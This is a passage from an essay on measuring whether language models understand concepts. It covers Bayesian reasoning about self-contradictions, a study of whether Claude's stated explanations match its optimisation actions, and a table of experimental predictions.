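Even a model with integrated understanding will sometimes contradict itself, so a mismatch can change the odds that a model's understanding is shallow but can't prove it. The size of the change depends on how often models with shallow understanding and models with integrated understanding each produce mismatches. The following example uses invented rates.

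Suppose a researcher starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to have shallow or integrated understanding. The model has to answer in a single word, with no room for working. In this format, a shallow model would contradict its explanation 30% of the time and an integrated model 10% of the time. After one mismatch, the probability that the model is shallow is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.10} = 0.75$$

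Now suppose that the model can answer in any form it likes. The shallow model still lacks the knowledge, so its rate falls only to 25%. The integrated model mostly needed more room, so its rate falls to 2%. A mismatch in this format gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.02} \approx 0.93$$

An easy format therefore produces fewer mismatches, but each one is stronger evidence. This holds only if easing the format cuts the integrated model's mismatch rate by a larger factor than the shallow model's. If it also cut the shallow model's rate to 5%, the result would be $0.05/0.07$, or 71%, which is slightly weaker evidence than a mismatch in the hard format.

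The probability of shallow understanding after a mismatch also depends on its probability beforehand. A researcher who initially gave shallow understanding only a 10% chance would raise that to 25% after a mismatch in the hard format and to 58% after one in the easy format.

The successes count too. Imagine that the model attempts ten questions in the hard format and contradicts itself once. If the attempts are independent, the odds of shallow to integrated understanding change by a factor of

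$$\frac{0.30}{0.10} \times \left(\frac{0.70}{0.90}\right)^9 \approx 0.31$$

This favours integrated understanding by about 3 to 1, although the mismatch alone favoured shallow understanding by 3 to 1. Researchers usually publish an example because the model failed on it, so readers who see only the example tend to overestimate how much it proves.

Nobody knows the real mismatch rates. Researchers could estimate the rate for integrated understanding by giving the same questions, in the same format, to people who clearly understand the concept. This is another reason the lack of a human baseline on the potemkin benchmark matters. The rate for shallow understanding is harder to estimate, but researchers could try training a model on definitions of invented concepts without examples of their use.

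### Why agreement doesn't prove understanding

Agreement, like mismatch, is imperfect evidence of how well a model understands. It can also come from a consistent misconception or from a reason written to fit the answer. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) examines cases where a model's reason for an action sounds convincing but the reason or the action is wrong.

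The experiments used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with a check on GPT-5.2. In each round, the model read some measurements, proposed an explanation for what was limiting performance, chose a change to make and saw the result. It did this in two settings:

- Speeding up programs: the model could give 12 kinds of hint to a compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions. It saw only rough indicators of what the processor was doing.
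- Training a small neural network to recognise images: it could make 24 changes to the training settings. It saw direct measurements of how training was going, such as the size of the errors.

An action counted as successful if performance improved, and an explanation counted as right if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted. With the compiler, 72% of actions succeeded but 41% of explanations were right. With the neural network, 60% of actions succeeded and 90% of explanations were right.

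In one compiler test, Claude proposed a change that would let the processor handle several numbers at once, saying it would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. The change followed from the explanation and seemed to work, but the explanation was wrong. Someone who checked only whether the two matched would have concluded that Claude understood why the program ran faster.

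In one of the neural network tests, Claude correctly diagnosed that a new training method had made learning unstable. It responded by limiting the size of the gradients, the signals that determine each update to the network, but the network's error on held-out data then rose from 0.77 to 1.17. This is not a mismatch either, because limiting large gradients is a sensible response to the instability Claude described. A treatment can fail even when the diagnosis is correct, and Chacón Sartori acknowledges that doctors can identify diseases they can't treat.

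These examples show that agreement between Claude's explanations and actions doesn't always coincide with success, but the study doesn't measure how often the two agreed. Chacón Sartori treats the internal consistency of the responses as a constant because they had to follow a JSON format with explicit reasoning. However, requiring a model to give a reason doesn't ensure that its action follows from that reason.

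The percentages also call for caution. The two settings differ in many ways besides the information the model was given, including the number of possible actions and the amount of good advice in the training data. An explanation could count as right just because a measurement happened to move in the predicted direction. In another test, which varied how many past rounds the model was given, actions succeeded 33.3% of the time with five rounds and 20.0% with ten. The paper doesn't explain why these rates are so far below 72%.

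Chacón Sartori concludes that understanding requires a consistent explanation that fits the facts, and also that the action be *based* on that explanation. A student who ignores the teacher's explanation and guesses the right answer fails this last requirement. The requirement is useful because it adds a causal link, which agreement alone can't establish. But the experiments don't show that Claude lacked this link, since an explanation can be wrong and still be the basis of an action. For example, doctors once blamed malaria on bad air from marshes. A doctor who drained a marsh to clear the air would have acted on that explanation, and fewer people might have fallen ill, because draining a marsh also removes mosquitoes. Researchers could look for the causal link in a model by altering its stated explanation, as in the test of chains of thought.

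### What each reading predicts

Four changes to an experiment would help distinguish the possible explanations for a mismatch. Researchers could simplify the output format, or ask for the explanation and the output in separate conversations. They could use an invented concept and supply its definition, so that the model can't rely on memorised examples. They could also show the model its wrong output and ask it to check and correct it.

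No single change is enough. Easing the format can remove slips as well as errors caused by the format itself, because the model has less to keep track of. A model that rejects its own error may have learned to judge answers as another separate skill. Nobody seems to have made all four changes with the same model and questions. The table gives the most likely result for each reading, including the reading that the model only partly understands the concept.

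| Reading | Format eased | Explanation and output in separate conversations | New concept | Model sees its own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate knowledge | Most mismatches remain, usually on the same questions | More mismatches, because the output can't draw on the written explanation | Many mismatches: the model can repeat the definition but has no learned pattern for using it | It may reject the error, but correcting it is no easier than before |
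| Slip in execution | Fewer mismatches, and different questions fail on each attempt | Little change | Somewhat more mismatches, which careful checking of each step removes | It usually finds and corrects the error |
| Cost of the format | Mismatches largely disappear | Little change if the output has the same format | About the same cost as for a familiar concept of equal difficulty | It corrects the error in free text but may repeat it in the required format |
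| Partial understanding | Fewer mismatches, but hard cases still fail | More mismatches on hard cases than on easy ones | Performance falls gradually as the concept gets less familiar | It finds obvious errors but misses subtle ones |
| Measurement error | Mismatches disappear if the new format is easier to grade | No change while the grading stays the same | No change while the grading stays the same | It defends its output, and a careful human grader agrees |
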